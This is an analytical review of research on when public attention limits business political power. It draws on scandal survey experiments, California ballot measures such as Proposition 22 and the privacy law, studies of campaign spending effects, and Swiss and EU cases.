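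More importantly, the table counts changes in policy, not defeats for business. One of the most prominent was permanent normal trade relations with China. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had made this a major goal and won against unions, environmentalists and human rights groups.

Attention may affect regulators mainly through politicians. *Policy Influence*, a chapter of Devin Judge-Lord's dissertation, examines campaigns that mobilise the public to pressure US agencies as they write rules. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups organised such campaigns, and coalitions that mobilised more legislators were more successful. There was little evidence that the campaigns directly increased success, but if groups organised them mostly when they expected to lose, that could have hidden a real effect.

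### What the samples leave out

Suppose officials consider 100 rules that business opposes, and companies quietly persuade them to drop 80. Officials formally propose the other 20, and companies defeat eight of those. A study of formal proposals would report that business won 40% of the time, although it blocked 88 of the 100 rules.

This is a serious problem for studies of proposed laws. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen, in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, list it as the first of three objections to their own earlier finding. The 2015 paper partly answers this objection by pointing out that business strongly opposed many of the Commission's proposals. The Commission presumably would not have made them if business had controlled the agenda. But that doesn't tell us how many other proposals the Commission dropped.

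Baumgartner and colleagues reduced the problem by asking about any issue a lobbyist was working on, even if Congress had not taken it up. Their method still misses issues that everyone considers hopeless. It also probably undercounts disputes that involve only agencies or courts, including those over many technical rules, because the engineers and lawyers who handle them often don't register as lobbyists.

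Quiet victories can leave almost no evidence even when the issue is in the sample. For example, civil rights groups seeking to reform the criminal justice system got plenty of press coverage, but no major bill appeared in Congress. Their opponents hadn't organised. One campaigner told the researchers that the opposition was "so strong that it doesn't need to be organized." A researcher measuring influence by counting lobbyists would have found no opposition.

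The European sample leaves out most of the quietest issues by design. Dür and colleagues included only proposals that at least two of five newspapers had mentioned, with six exceptions. Rasmussen and colleagues started with questions that pollsters had chosen to ask. Both studies therefore compare issues that had some attention with issues that had more, and provide little evidence about issues that had none.

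The European study's news counts measure voters' concern especially indirectly, because two of its five publications, Agence Europe and European Voice, mainly served people who followed EU politics for work. The American index included speeches in Congress, which measure what politicians care about. Random errors in measures like these usually make a real effect look smaller, so the weak results for salience are not strong evidence that voters' attention doesn't matter.

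### Agreement and conflict with the case studies

In both the statistical studies and the cases, business does best when no organised group opposes it. On the 39 European issues where no citizen group lobbied, business gained about 8 points on average. An extreme example is the Dutch committee that had no union members and wrote a weak corporate governance code.

The evidence conflicts on how well business does when few voters are watching. The case studies of takeover law suggest that managers usually get their way, but business often lost ground on EU regulations that few voters had probably heard of. The EU's data protection law is similar to those regulations, since the Commission had proposed strict rules long before Snowden's leaks. Low public attention may help business much less when officials have their own reasons to regulate.

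The status quo advantage might also explain part of the Dutch managers' success, since any law is difficult to change. The managers were defending existing rules, and defenders usually win in Washington whether or not the public is paying attention. Thomas Minder's victory over executive pay also fits this explanation if attention mainly helped him overcome resistance to change.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when business wants a new law. If attention weakens business, companies should prefer to seek the law quietly. If attention mainly makes change easier, it could help them, as it may have helped the Business Roundtable on trade with China. AI companies that oppose new safety rules are defending the status quo, so attention should hurt them under either explanation. A better test would be a company's campaign to have Congress override state AI laws, because that company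 is seeking change.

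## Experiments on news coverage and corporate scandals

Counting news stories can't show whether coverage hurts business or only begins once business is already in trouble. A survey experiment avoids this problem because researchers choose at random who reads an article about a corporate scandal and who reads one about something dull. They then ask everyone the same questions about regulation. A difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must therefore come from the article.

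These experiments isolate the effect of coverage on what people demand of government, but they can't show whether legislators respond. Legislators care how many voters will notice an issue and switch their votes over it. In an experiment, everyone in one group is made to notice the issue, and the questions are usually about opinions instead of votes. Participants also answer minutes after reading, while an election may be a year away.

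### Articles about bank scandals

Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, became interested in scandals partly because of a Senate hearing. In April 2010 Republicans were blocking the Dodd–Frank bill, which tightened the rules for American banks after the financial crisis. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin led an 11-hour interrogation of executives from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He read out internal emails, including one that called an investment the bank had sold to clients a "shitty deal". The Republicans stopped blocking the bill within days. According to Culpepper and Lee, quoted in Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, but opposing it had become politically damaging.

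*The Art of the Shitty Deal*, by Culpepper and Lee, used a 2016 online experiment to test how such stories affect voters. Some articles emphasised Goldman's deal-making and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, while others emphasised rules on conflicts of interest. Compared with the control group, people who read about Blankfein as the face of banking reacted more negatively, wanted more regulation and blamed banks more for the crisis.

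In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee report a much larger test, run in 2020. They surveyed 27,673 people in six countries, and 17,474 took part in the first experiment. The control group read about the ordinary business of a company such as Office Depot or Carrefour. Other groups read one of five versions of a story about a real scandal at a large bank in their own country. One version gave only the basic facts. The others added comments from a left-wing party, comments from a right-wing party, an account of how banks had captured their regulators, or the story of a victim. Participants then responded to six statements, including one on jailing executives who take excessive risks. The researchers combined the responses into a scale from 1 (least regulation) to 5 (most).

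All five versions raised average support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points. If one reader in ten moved up a full point and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.10. An upbeat article about a bank and its chief executive had no significant effect. Lee, a former political organiser, said in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026) that he had expected the victim's story to be much more powerful than the bare facts, but it made little difference.

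Later that year the researchers repeated the experiment with a different bank in each country, using only the version about captured regulators. The average effect was smaller, at 0.06 points, and was statistically significant in a different set of countries.

| | First scandal | Significant effect? | Second scandal | Significant effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | Westpac | Yes | Commonwealth Bank | Yes |
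| **France** | Société Générale | Yes | BNP Paribas | Yes |
| **Germany** | Deutsche Bank | Yes | Wirecard | No |
| **Switzerland** | UBS | No | Raiffeisen | No |
| **United Kingdom** | Lloyds | No | RBS | Yes |
| **United States** | Wells Fargo | Yes | Goldman Sachs | No |

Culpepper and colleagues suggest that Swiss readers did not react because they trust banks more. Average trust in big banks was 4.0 on a nine-point scale in Switzerland, compared with 3.6 in Australia, where both articles had an effect. They attribute the lack of effect in the United States in the second round to the heated election campaign of September 2020. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and much of the variation between countries may be noise. A scandal article seems to raise support for regulation slightly on average, but coverage of any particular scandal may not.

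### Whether readers also care more

*Banklash* measured what people want but not how much they care, which Culpepper's original claim depends on. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) measured both. Their article described how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used a Facebook app to get private information on as many as 87 million people, which it could use to target voters. The scandal broke in 2018. Five years later, 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States completed a first survey and then, starting ten days later, an experiment.

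The article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. It raised the importance people attached to the issue more, by 0.44 points on average. People on the right reacted about as strongly as people on the left. Among those who read the article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% before the experiment to 50% afterwards for centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% for progressives.

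This is the most direct experimental evidence that coverage can raise salience, but the question measured how important the issue was "to you personally", not how it ranked against other issues. A reader could raise their rating of technology regulation from 3 to 4 and still vote based entirely on inflation. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have annoyed readers as much as the original scandal did.

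Readers became much angrier, by 1.58 points, and in a statistical model anger accounts for nearly all of the article's effects. The role of anger is less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned articles, not anger. Readers also learned new facts, which may have changed their views directly.

On average, readers said they were more likely to protest, sign a petition or contact a politician about technology companies, although the increase was not significant in France or the United Kingdom. The readers who came to care more had started out unusually inactive on the issue. Culpepper and colleagues take this as a sign that scandals can rouse people who normally ignore politics. The pattern may partly be a statistical artefact, since people who happen to give low answers in one survey tend to give higher ones in the next.

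### Coverage that helps the company

A news story can also turn people against regulators. The European Commission ruled that Apple should pay Ireland €13 billion in back tax, and the Irish government appealed against the ruling. In an *Irish Times* poll, 47% of voters thought the government was right to appeal and 39% thought it was wrong.

*The role of the media in shaping attitudes toward corporate tax avoidance* (Kneafsey and Regan, 2022) reports a survey experiment on this ruling. People who read articles questioning the fairness of Ireland's treatment of Apple were more likely to acknowledge that it harmed other EU countries, though acknowledging this harm is not the same as demanding that Ireland collect the money. The more nationalistic the article, the more likely readers were to disagree with the ruling.

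The public followed the Apple case closely, and many voters sided with the government defending the company's tax bill. Whether attention hurts a company therefore depends on whether people see a rich firm avoiding tax or foreign officials interfering with a national success.

### Latent opinion and policy entrepreneurs

*Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Lee's book, uses these experiments to explain how scandals lead to laws. It starts with latent opinion, the political scientist V. O. Key's term for views that people hold but don't act on until an event prompts them to. Many voters may think large companies have too much power but vote on immigration or taxes instead, without knowing how many others share their view. During a scandal, everybody hears the same simple story at once. People get angry and can see that others are angry too, so politicians begin to fear losing their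 seats.

But anger alone doesn't produce laws, so the book gives a central role to policy entrepreneurs, people who have spent years promoting a particular reform and have a proposal ready when the chance comes. Examples include Levin, who worked inside government, and Max Schrems, an Austrian outside government who fought Facebook in the courts over privacy.

Timing matters for the same reason. Edward Snowden's leaks saved Europe's data protection law because legislators were already working on the bill. According to Culpepper, privacy advocates in the Obama administration had no bill ready when the leaks came out. By the time they had one, the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, was trying to repair relations with technology companies, and a much weakened proposal died.

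It is less clear whether scandals reveal opinions or create them. Culpepper told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that they do both, but that the views largely exist beforehand. In the Facebook experiment, however, people who were already angry at technology companies moved by 0.13 points, while those who weren't moved by 0.32. Perhaps the angry group already wanted so much regulation that it had little room to move, but the result still counts somewhat against the idea that existing anger gives scandals their force.

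Lee also concedes that if researchers pooled every scandal, the average effect might be small and only weakly positive. He defends the book as a study of what is possible. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that the successful cases in the book can show how a scandal defeats business without showing how often this happens.

### Cambridge Analytica and California's privacy law

California's privacy law shows the whole sequence. Culpepper described it in the interview with Grossmann.

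1. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, decided to campaign for privacy rules. Congress was not going to pass any, so he turned to a ballot measure, a proposed law on which Californians vote directly if enough of them sign a petition.
2. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018. State legislators concluded that Mactaggart's measure would pass, and decided to pass a law themselves because they could amend it later.
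3. Technology companies immediately set about weakening the new law.
4. Mactaggart wrote a second measure, more than 50 pages long, which legislators could amend only to make privacy protection stronger. About 56% of voters approved it in 2020.
5. The companies turned to other states. Culpepper says that Amazon wrote a weaker bill for Virginia, which a legislator copied and the state passed. Twenty states now have privacy laws, and California's is by far the strongest.

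Mactaggart's success is good evidence that a scandal can help a prepared campaigner, but he could also use the ballot to bypass the legislature, much as Thomas Minder did in Switzerland. California legislators had to act because voters were about to decide the matter themselves. Congress, which faced no such vote, passed no comparable law, even though Americans everywhere could read about Cambridge Analytica.

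The ban on weakening amendments dealt with another problem, which is that companies keep lobbying after the public loses interest. Dodd–Frank had no such protection. In 2018 Congress and President Trump exempted more banks from some of its requirements. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

### FTX and the divided audience

No major reform followed the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, although the scandal should have given reformers an excellent opportunity. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken money from the exchange to trade through another firm he owned. Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed that he was guilty of fraud.

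Culpepper and Lee distinguish hard issues, on which people have to work out what they think, from easy ones, on which they already have a gut reaction. They expect scandals to change more minds on hard issues. This partly reverses the argument of *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that hard issues help managers because outsiders must rely on managers' expertise. If voters also lack fixed opinions on hard issues, a scandal can change their minds quickly.

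That helps explain how people reacted to a scandal at ExxonMobil, whose scientists had modelled global warming accurately in the late 1970s while the company later emphasised uncertainty in public. Reading about this made Europeans want more climate regulation. In the United States, where climate had become an easy issue, it had the same effect on Democrats but not on Republicans. Cryptocurrency is different, because more than 70% of Americans say they don't know much about it. By Culpepper and Lee's own reasoning, the FTX scandal should therefore have changed public opinion.

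They blame the media. Left-leaning outlets treated FTX's collapse as a failure of regulation, while right-leaning ones treated it as the moral failure of a man who gave money to Democrats. According to Prospect, 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, as did 42% of those who first heard the news from a left-leaning source. Among Republicans, 14% blamed a lack of regulation, as did 12% of those who relied on a right-leaning source.

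Party seems to have mattered more than news outlet in these results, at least for Republicans, whose answers hardly varied by outlet. People also choose their news, so Democrats who watch MSNBC may have favoured regulation before they started watching. Even in the group most likely to blame weak regulation, fewer than half did.

### Can scandals still reach everyone?

The FTX coverage illustrates Culpepper's 2021 warning that "parallel media universes" would make it easier for companies to pursue interests that most people oppose. Prospect's reviewer thinks this may already have happened, and complains that the book's most compelling examples are at least ten years old. The reviewer overlooks California's laws of 2018 and 2020, although FTX is more recent than both.

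The experiments support part of a more hopeful view, that partisans can react alike to the same story about a company. Left and right responded similarly to the Facebook article, and in *Banklash*, adding a party's comments barely changed the effect. But the researchers gave everyone the story, whereas in ordinary life a Fox News viewer and an MSNBC viewer may get different versions of it or not hear it at all.

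A proper test of Culpepper's worry would let people choose their own news during a real scandal and then track their opinions. The FTX survey comes closest, and it supports the worry. Culpepper still argues that corporate scandals are among the few stories that left-wing and right-wing outlets cover in similar ways, but he also points out that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the French billionaire Vincent Bolloré own major media outlets. In the book's final chapter, he and Lee acknowledge that billionaires can now immediately cast doubt on scandals that would once have restrained them.

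### Culpepper and Lee's opinions about AI

In his 2026 interviews, Culpepper called AI a classic case of latent opinion. He said majorities on both the left and the right want more regulation, but politicians hold back because the economy depends on AI investment and they fear falling behind China. He thinks a safety failure, such as a system going wrong in military use, could trigger regulation, as could a financial crisis if AI companies cannot earn back what they have spent. When such an event comes, he told Grossmann, "you can bet you're going to get big AI regulation." He expects governments to over-regulate at first and then remove some of the rules.

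Lee has said less about AI. In an interview with Simon, *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*, he compared today's technology giants to the industrial monopolies of the late nineteenth century. He recalled that about 200 food safety bills had failed in Congress before Upton Sinclair's exposé of the meat industry helped one pass.

These are informed opinions, not findings. Culpepper's prediction has no date and covers events as different as a stock market crash and an attack on hospitals, so it would be hard to prove wrong. His own research also gives reasons to doubt it, because he and his colleagues expect scandals to unite the public less when they involve politically active chief executives. If voters already associate the head of an AI company with one party, even a clear case of wrongdoing could divide them, as FTX did.

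## Ballot campaigns and what business spending buys

On 3 November 2020, California voters passed Alastair Mactaggart's second privacy measure. They also approved Proposition 22, which several technology companies had sponsored to exempt themselves from a new labour law. Ballot measures are the hardest test of Culpepper's claim because the public decides them after months of advertising, and companies can't settle them with a few officials. If business can still win by outspending its opponents, public attention limits its power less than the claim implies.

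### Proposition 22

In 2018 the California Supreme Court made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who lack employees' rights to a minimum wage and sick pay. The legislature wrote the ruling into law in September 2019 with Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5). Under its "ABC" test, described in JD Supra's *The Gig Continues*, a company must show that a contractor is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The second condition was especially difficult for Uber and Lyft, since driving passengers is their usual business.

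Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash began funding a ballot campaign in August 2019, before the governor had signed AB 5 (Ballotpedia, *With funding from Uber, Lyft, and Doordash, campaign behind California Proposition 22*, 2020). Two other delivery companies, Instacart and Postmates, joined them. Their measure, Proposition 22, would define app-based drivers as contractors but give them some benefits, including minimum pay rates and mileage payments (The Markup, 2020). Unions objected that drivers would get more as employees.

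According to the economist John Matsusaka (2025), the companies put in about $205 million, almost 11 times the roughly $19 million that the unions raised. It was the most expensive ballot campaign in the state's history at the time.

In the California Secretary of State's official voter guide (2020), supporters said that drivers wanted to stay independent and that Proposition 22 would save hundreds of thousands of jobs. Opponents replied that billion-dollar companies were writing their own exemption from the law. Bloomberg Government's *Stoking of Pre-Uber 'Dark Ages' Drives California Ballot Message* describes how the companies also warned customers that they might lose their rides and takeaway deliveries. Uber and Lyft threatened to leave California if they lost. PBS's *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers* mentions television advertisements, mailings, and messages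 to customers and drivers inside the apps. People who opened Uber to order a car saw a pop-up reading "Yes on 22", for which the unions had no equivalent.

A University of California, Berkeley poll taken six weeks before the vote on Proposition 22 found 39% of likely voters in favour and 25% undecided, which leaves about 36% against (Los Angeles Times, *How Uber, Lyft, DoorDash won Proposition 22*, 2020). The measure passed with 58%. If nobody else changed sides, the companies won 19 of the 25 undecided points, or about three-quarters. This is a surprisingly large share, because Californians who have doubts about a measure tend to vote no (Baldassare and Klaus, *Affordability Is the Top Issue on California's November Ballot*, 2026).

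If the undecided voters had split like everyone else, the measure would still have passed with about 52%. The last six weeks of campaigning may have turned a narrow victory into an easy one. But the companies had already put in $181 million by early September, so the poll doesn't show what voters thought before the campaign began.

The companies had also made the law hard to change. Legislators could amend it only with a seven-eighths majority in each house, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. In January 2021 the Service Employees International Union and four drivers sued to strike down the measure, and a trial judge ruled it invalid. In March 2023 an appeal court restored most of it but removed a provision on what counted as an amendment, according to California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional* (2024). The provision had restricted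 the legislature's power to pass related laws, such as one letting drivers organise.

The California Supreme Court issued the last ruling, *Castellanos v. State of California*, in July 2024. The drivers argued that voters could not exclude them from workers' compensation because the state constitution gave the legislature power over it. The judges unanimously held that voters share this power. They did not decide whether other parts of the measure improperly restrict the legislature, because nobody had raised that question in the appeal.

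### Why spending totals mislead

Proposition 22 can't show how much the money mattered, because nobody knows how Californians would have voted without it. The obvious next step is to compare many measures. de Figueiredo (2005), in *How Much Does Money Matter in a Direct Democracy?*, gives the equation that most researchers had used:

vote share = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (spending for) + *β*₂ × (spending against) + *γX* + *ε*

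Here *X* stands for known features of the measure and the election, and *ε* for unmeasured factors. If money works for both sides, *β*₁ should be positive and *β*₂ negative. Most studies found that *β*₂ was negative but could not distinguish *β*₁ from zero, which suggested that spending against a measure reduced its vote while spending in favour had no effect. If so, it is unclear why anyone would pay for a "yes" campaign.

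Campaigns spend most when they expect a close vote, so their spending is correlated with *ε*, which includes how popular the measure was to begin with. Suppose every $10 million spent in favour adds one percentage point. One measure starts with 65% support, and its supporters spend nothing, so it gets 65%. Another starts with 47%, and its supporters spend $40 million, so it gets 51%. The spending won the second measure its majority, but that measure still finished 14 points behind the first. A researcher who looked only at spending and results would wrongly conclude that spending reduced support.

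The same problem can hide the effect of opponents' money. An industry has little reason to fight a measure that would fail anyway, so it spends most against the popular ones.

### What campaigns add

The economist Thomas Stratmann got around part of this problem by comparing counties instead of whole measures. He counted television advertisements on 18 California measures between 2000 and 2004. After adjusting for each measure's statewide popularity and how readily each county voted yes in general, he tested whether a measure did better than expected in counties where its supporters advertised more. In a given county, 100 extra advertisements in favour raised the "yes" share by 1.2 percentage points, and 100 extra against lowered it by 0.6.

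De Figueiredo points out that these effects are small. The average county saw 428 advertisements for a measure and 190 against it. If the effects simply add up, supporters gained about five points and opponents reduced that gain by about one.

The adjustment also misses how a county's support varies with the type of measure. A Republican county may like tax cuts and dislike tax increases, but the model assigns it a single level of willingness to vote yes. If campaigns advertise most where voters already lean their way, the estimated effect of advertising will include votes that the advertisements did not change. Stratmann partly dealt with this by analysing liberal and conservative measures separately, and the results were similar.

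De Figueiredo, Chang-Ho Ji and Thad Kousser tried a different method on California ballot measures from 1976 to 1998. They looked for something that would affect spending without directly affecting votes, and chose the size of the gain or loss to an industry. For example, casinos with billions of dollars at stake will spend heavily on a measure even though they can't vote on it. The early results broadly agreed with Stratmann's, although tests of the method gave mixed results. The method would fail, for example, if people voted against a measure because it would make one industry rich.

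More recent estimates are much smaller. In a preliminary draft, *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps*, Aspuru and Navarro (2023) studied the 50 measures with the most television advertising between 2010 and 2020. They compared a few counties that get their television from another state with neighbouring counties. California's Alpine and Mono counties, for example, are in the Reno, Nevada market. Campaigns buy fewer advertisements there because most viewers can't vote in California, a reason unrelated to the two counties' politics. In these comparisons, running 1,000 more advertisements than the other side was associated with a lead about 1.1 points larger.

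The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2012). Rogers and Middleton worked with Defend Oregon, a political committee that planned to send voter guides to most of the state's households before the 2008 election. The committee supported four measures and opposed eight. Rogers and Middleton randomly chose 500 small and medium-sized precincts to get the guides and 200 to go without, then compared the official results.

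Results on ten of the twelve measures moved in the direction the committee wanted, by between 2.5 and 6 points of margin (the gap between "yes" and "no"). The other two measures had no real opposition, and few of the guides mentioned them. Turnout did not change, so the guides must have changed how people voted. Two measures that the committee opposed, on prison sentences and political funds, lost by about 2 points and 1 point respectively. The guides cut their margins by 5 or 6 points in the experiment, so both measures would probably have passed without the guides.

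The campaign cost about $1.84 for each vote added to the margin on each measure. Seven donors supplied 80% of the committee's budget, which suggests a few rich contributors can change the law with a fairly cheap campaign. But the guides may have been unusually persuasive. Most looked like neutral summaries, and Oregonians vote by post, so many people probably had the guide in front of them as they filled in the ballot.

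The table shows all three sets of results on the same scale. The Oregon figures are half the change in margin, because a voter who switches from "no" to "yes" changes the margin by two votes.

| Campaign | Effect of supporting a measure on its "yes" share | Effect of opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 TV advertisements, California, 2000–2004 | +1.2 points | −0.6 points |
| 100 TV advertisements, border counties, 2010–2020 | +0.04 points | −0.07 points |
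| One or two mailed guides, Oregon, 2008 | about +2 points | about −1 to −3 points |

The figures in the second row are roughly a tenth of those in the first for opponents and a thirtieth for supporters. One likely reason is that the later campaigns were far larger, and a voter's two-hundredth advertisement persuades less than the first. If so, the companies behind Proposition 22 spent ten times as much as the unions but got less than ten times as much persuasion. The unions' $19 million was enough to put their case to voters at least a few times.

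### Blocking and passing

Business does much better at defeating ballot measures than at passing them. The best-known evidence is political scientist Elisabeth Gerber's book *The Populist Paradox*, which used surveys of interest groups and financial records from 168 campaigns in eight states. It compared economic groups, such as companies and trade associations, with citizen groups, which have many individual members. According to Newswise's (1999) summary, economic groups were good at blocking other people's initiatives and pressuring politicians, but citizen groups were much better at passing new laws.

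PPIC's *How Interest Groups Use the Initiative Process in California* gives figures from Gerber's study of 31 initiatives between 1988 and 1990. Economic groups contributed $99 million and used 78% of it to oppose measures. Only 22% of the measures they supported passed, compared with 60% of those citizen groups supported. The measures economic groups opposed failed 58% of the time.

Even that blocking record is weaker than it looks, because some of the measures that economic groups opposed came from other economic groups, and 80% of those failed. When a citizen group supported a measure and economic groups opposed it, the measure passed 64% of the time. With so few initiatives, each percentage depends on the results of a handful of measures, but they aren't evidence that industry could block any measure it disliked.

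In *Is Direct Democracy Good or Bad for Corporations and Unions?*, Matsusaka (2023) found a similar pattern over a much longer period. He examined the content of every state initiative from 1904 to 2021 and found more that were against business than for it. Between 2000 and 2020, California businesses opposed initiatives more often than they supported them. On election days, the share prices of companies that had contributed to a campaign rose when initiatives failed and fell when they passed.

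The evidence is mixed on whether advertisements against a measure persuade more people than those in favour. Stratmann found that advertisements in favour persuade more, the border counties suggest the opposite but not conclusively, and the Oregon guides worked in both directions. A better explanation for opponents' success is that they only need to raise doubts, since a doubtful voter tends to keep the law as it is, while supporters have to convince people that the change is worthwhile. Companies that propose a law to benefit themselves also tend to start with an unpopular idea.

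Proposition 22 looks like an exception because business passed a new law against organised opposition, but voters' caution, which usually hurts the side proposing a law, may have helped the companies here. They had held off AB 5 in court and were still treating drivers as contractors on election day, so Uber customers who wanted to avoid change had reason to vote "yes".

Two gambling measures on California's 2022 ballot are more typical. CalMatters' *California election results* (2022) reports that voters rejected both. Online betting companies spent well over $100 million backing one of them, but Native American tribes that ran casinos spent even more opposing it, and more than four in five voters voted against it.

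### An expensive victory and an expensive defeat

In 2012 Californians voted on whether to require labels on genetically modified food. In a September poll, about 60% supported the measure. Seed and food companies, led by Monsanto, spent about $46 million opposing it, and its supporters spent about $9 million. The companies argued that labels would raise grocery bills and that the rules had arbitrary exemptions. Support fell to 44% by late October, and about 51% of voters rejected the measure.

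Carmakers, by contrast, failed to defeat a "right to repair" measure in Massachusetts in 2020. It required them to give owners and independent garages access to the repair data that newer cars send wirelessly. The carmakers spent about $26 million, partly on advertisements suggesting that stalkers could use the data to find women, but 75% of voters approved the measure. The carmakers then sued, and the state did not begin to enforce the law until 2023.

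Unlike the food companies, the carmakers faced opponents who could match their spending. Chains that sell car parts, such as AutoZone, helped to raise about $25 million in support of the measure. One industry therefore defeated another, so the vote provides little evidence about the power of business as a whole. Massachusetts voters had also backed an earlier repair measure by an even larger majority in 2012, and anyone who has paid for a car repair can see the benefit of having more garages to choose from. Food labelling was less familiar, so the companies probably had more room to change voters' minds.

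California's 2026 vote on taxing billionaires resembles the labelling case. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of up to 5% on people's assets above $1 billion. Baldassare and Klaus report that 54% of likely voters supported it in early polling. Prominent technology leaders then spent millions of dollars to defeat it, according to AP's *Billionaires spent big to fight California wealth tax. Voters rejected it* (2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and the measure failed.

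*Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, so they had not turned against taxing the rich in general. The billionaires' money may not explain the difference between the two results. The income tax started further ahead, at 62%, and voters only had to make an existing tax permanent. The tax on billionaires was new and, like most new proposals, might have lost support even in a quieter campaign.

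### Do these victories refute the claim?

One defence of Culpepper's claim is that public attention made it harder for the app companies to win. Before 2018 they treated drivers as contractors without needing a public vote. Once unions and legislators took up the issue, the companies had to spend $205 million, give drivers some new benefits and fight in court for years to keep the same arrangement. Matsusaka argues more generally that business does worse when the public votes because its usual tools, such as lobbying, donations and jobs for politicians' relatives, don't work on millions of people.

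But a high price limits business only if it stops companies from paying. If hiring drivers as employees would have cost the companies $1 billion a year, the whole campaign would have paid for itself in under three months. On those figures, the price of campaigning under public attention would keep out small firms and citizen groups but would hardly deter an industry with that much at stake.

Proposition 22 also complicates the claim that public attention limits business power, because the companies lost in the legislature and won among the voters. Unions had inside influence in Sacramento, where Democrats friendly to labour held the majority, so the companies gained by involving the public. This fits Schattschneider's expectation that the losing side will try to draw more people into a fight. But it also shows that public attention helps business when its opponents dominate quiet politics.

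But a ballot measure may not be very noisy in Culpepper's sense, because putting a question on the ballot doesn't make voters rank it above other issues. Proposition 22 shared its ballot with a presidential election, and a quarter of likely voters had no opinion on it six weeks before the election. In Oregon, one or two leaflets moved margins by several points, which suggests voters hadn't cared much about the measures beforehand. Such votes partly test how well money persuades people who aren't paying attention. By contrast, the Swiss vote on executive pay followed years of public anger, and business lost despite a well-funded campaign.

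The food labelling vote is therefore the strongest of these cases against the claim. A majority seemed to want labels, which business opposed, and that majority disappeared during a campaign in which business had five times as much money. But the early support may have been shallow. To find out, a researcher would need to know how much voters cared about labels in September, as well as how many told pollsters they supported them. Proposition 22 is weaker evidence because the companies were slightly ahead in the September poll, so they had no settled majority to overcome.

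Studies of ballot results also leave out the fights that companies avoid. In 2026 OpenAI and a group of child-safety advocates were heading for rival ballot initiatives on AI in California. Baldassare and Klaus report that the two sides agreed to work together instead, and voters got no AI measure. The advocates may have won either more or less from OpenAI than they could have at the polls, but the threat of an expensive public vote gave both sides a reason to bargain in private.

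## How business wins public arguments without outspending everyone

The food companies that defeated California's labelling measure had five times as much money as its supporters. In other public fights that business has won, its message and allies seem to have mattered more than its spending. Swiss business associations persuaded voters that a tax on large inheritances would destroy family firms. German banks won looser capital rules by talking about loans to small companies, and Uber turned its passengers against the mayor of New York. All three wins count against Culpepper's claim, because business did well after the issue got more public attention.

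### A tax on heirs becomes a threat to family firms

In June 2015 the Swiss voted on a left-wing proposal to tax inheritances above 2 million francs at 20%. The revenue would have helped pay for state pensions, so most people stood to gain. Mach and colleagues report that the proposal had wide support in polls when the campaign began, but 71% of voters rejected it.

Patrick Emmenegger and Paul Marx (2019), in *The Politics of Inequality as Organised Spectacle*, attribute much of this result to how business described the tax. Business associations commissioned studies that got wide press coverage, and argued that the proposal would kill small and medium-sized firms. Before any relief for family businesses, the heir to a factory worth 5 million francs would have owed 600,000 francs, or 20% of the value above the 2 million threshold, and much of the heir's wealth might be tied up in machinery.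 The associations warned that investment would fall and many jobs would disappear. Allied parties and the media repeated the argument, and Emmenegger and Marx found that it had a major effect on how people voted.

The warning worked because firms do decide where to invest, and voters can't check a forecast of those decisions. It was enough for voters to believe that the local factory might close. In this case structural power influenced voters, rather than ministers as it usually does.

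Business was also united, from small firms to the largest multinationals. If some employers had called the tax harmless, voters would have had good reason to doubt the others' warnings. Similar warnings failed in the Brexit campaign, where business was divided. Swiss business had also been divided in February 2014, when 50.3% of voters approved quotas on foreign workers. Culpepper counts that vote as a defeat for united business, but Mach and colleagues point out that the small-business federation was split and that its president sat on the committee behind the initiative. Thomas Minder, who beat Economiesuisse on executive pay, also ran a small company. Swiss business seems to do best in public when small firms are on its side.

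A simpler explanation for the 2015 result is that some of the early support would probably have disappeared whatever business said. Emmenegger himself told Swissinfo that early enthusiasm often fades in Swiss campaigns, and not only on taxes. In German focus groups, opponents of taxing the rich kept their position during debates, while supporters became less keen once they heard the other side. In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected another inheritance tax, of 50% on amounts above 50 million francs. The 2025 tax also spared most small firms and still did worse, although its much higher rate makes the two votes hard to compare.

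### German banks and credit for small firms

After the 2008 financial crisis, an international agreement called Basel III required banks to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses when loans go bad. For a €1 million business loan with a standard risk weighting, the required capital would rise from €80,000 to €105,000. Banks dislike such rules because capital is expensive, but few voters in 2010 would have protested on their behalf.

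When the European Union put Basel III into law, it multiplied the capital requirement on loans to small and medium-sized firms by about 0.76, which brings a requirement of €105,000 back down to €80,000. *Response to discussion Paper and Call for Evidence on SMEs*, a submission to the European Banking Authority, confirms that the discount was meant to cancel out an increase in capital requirements. Banks therefore won an exemption from part of a reform meant mainly to make them safer.

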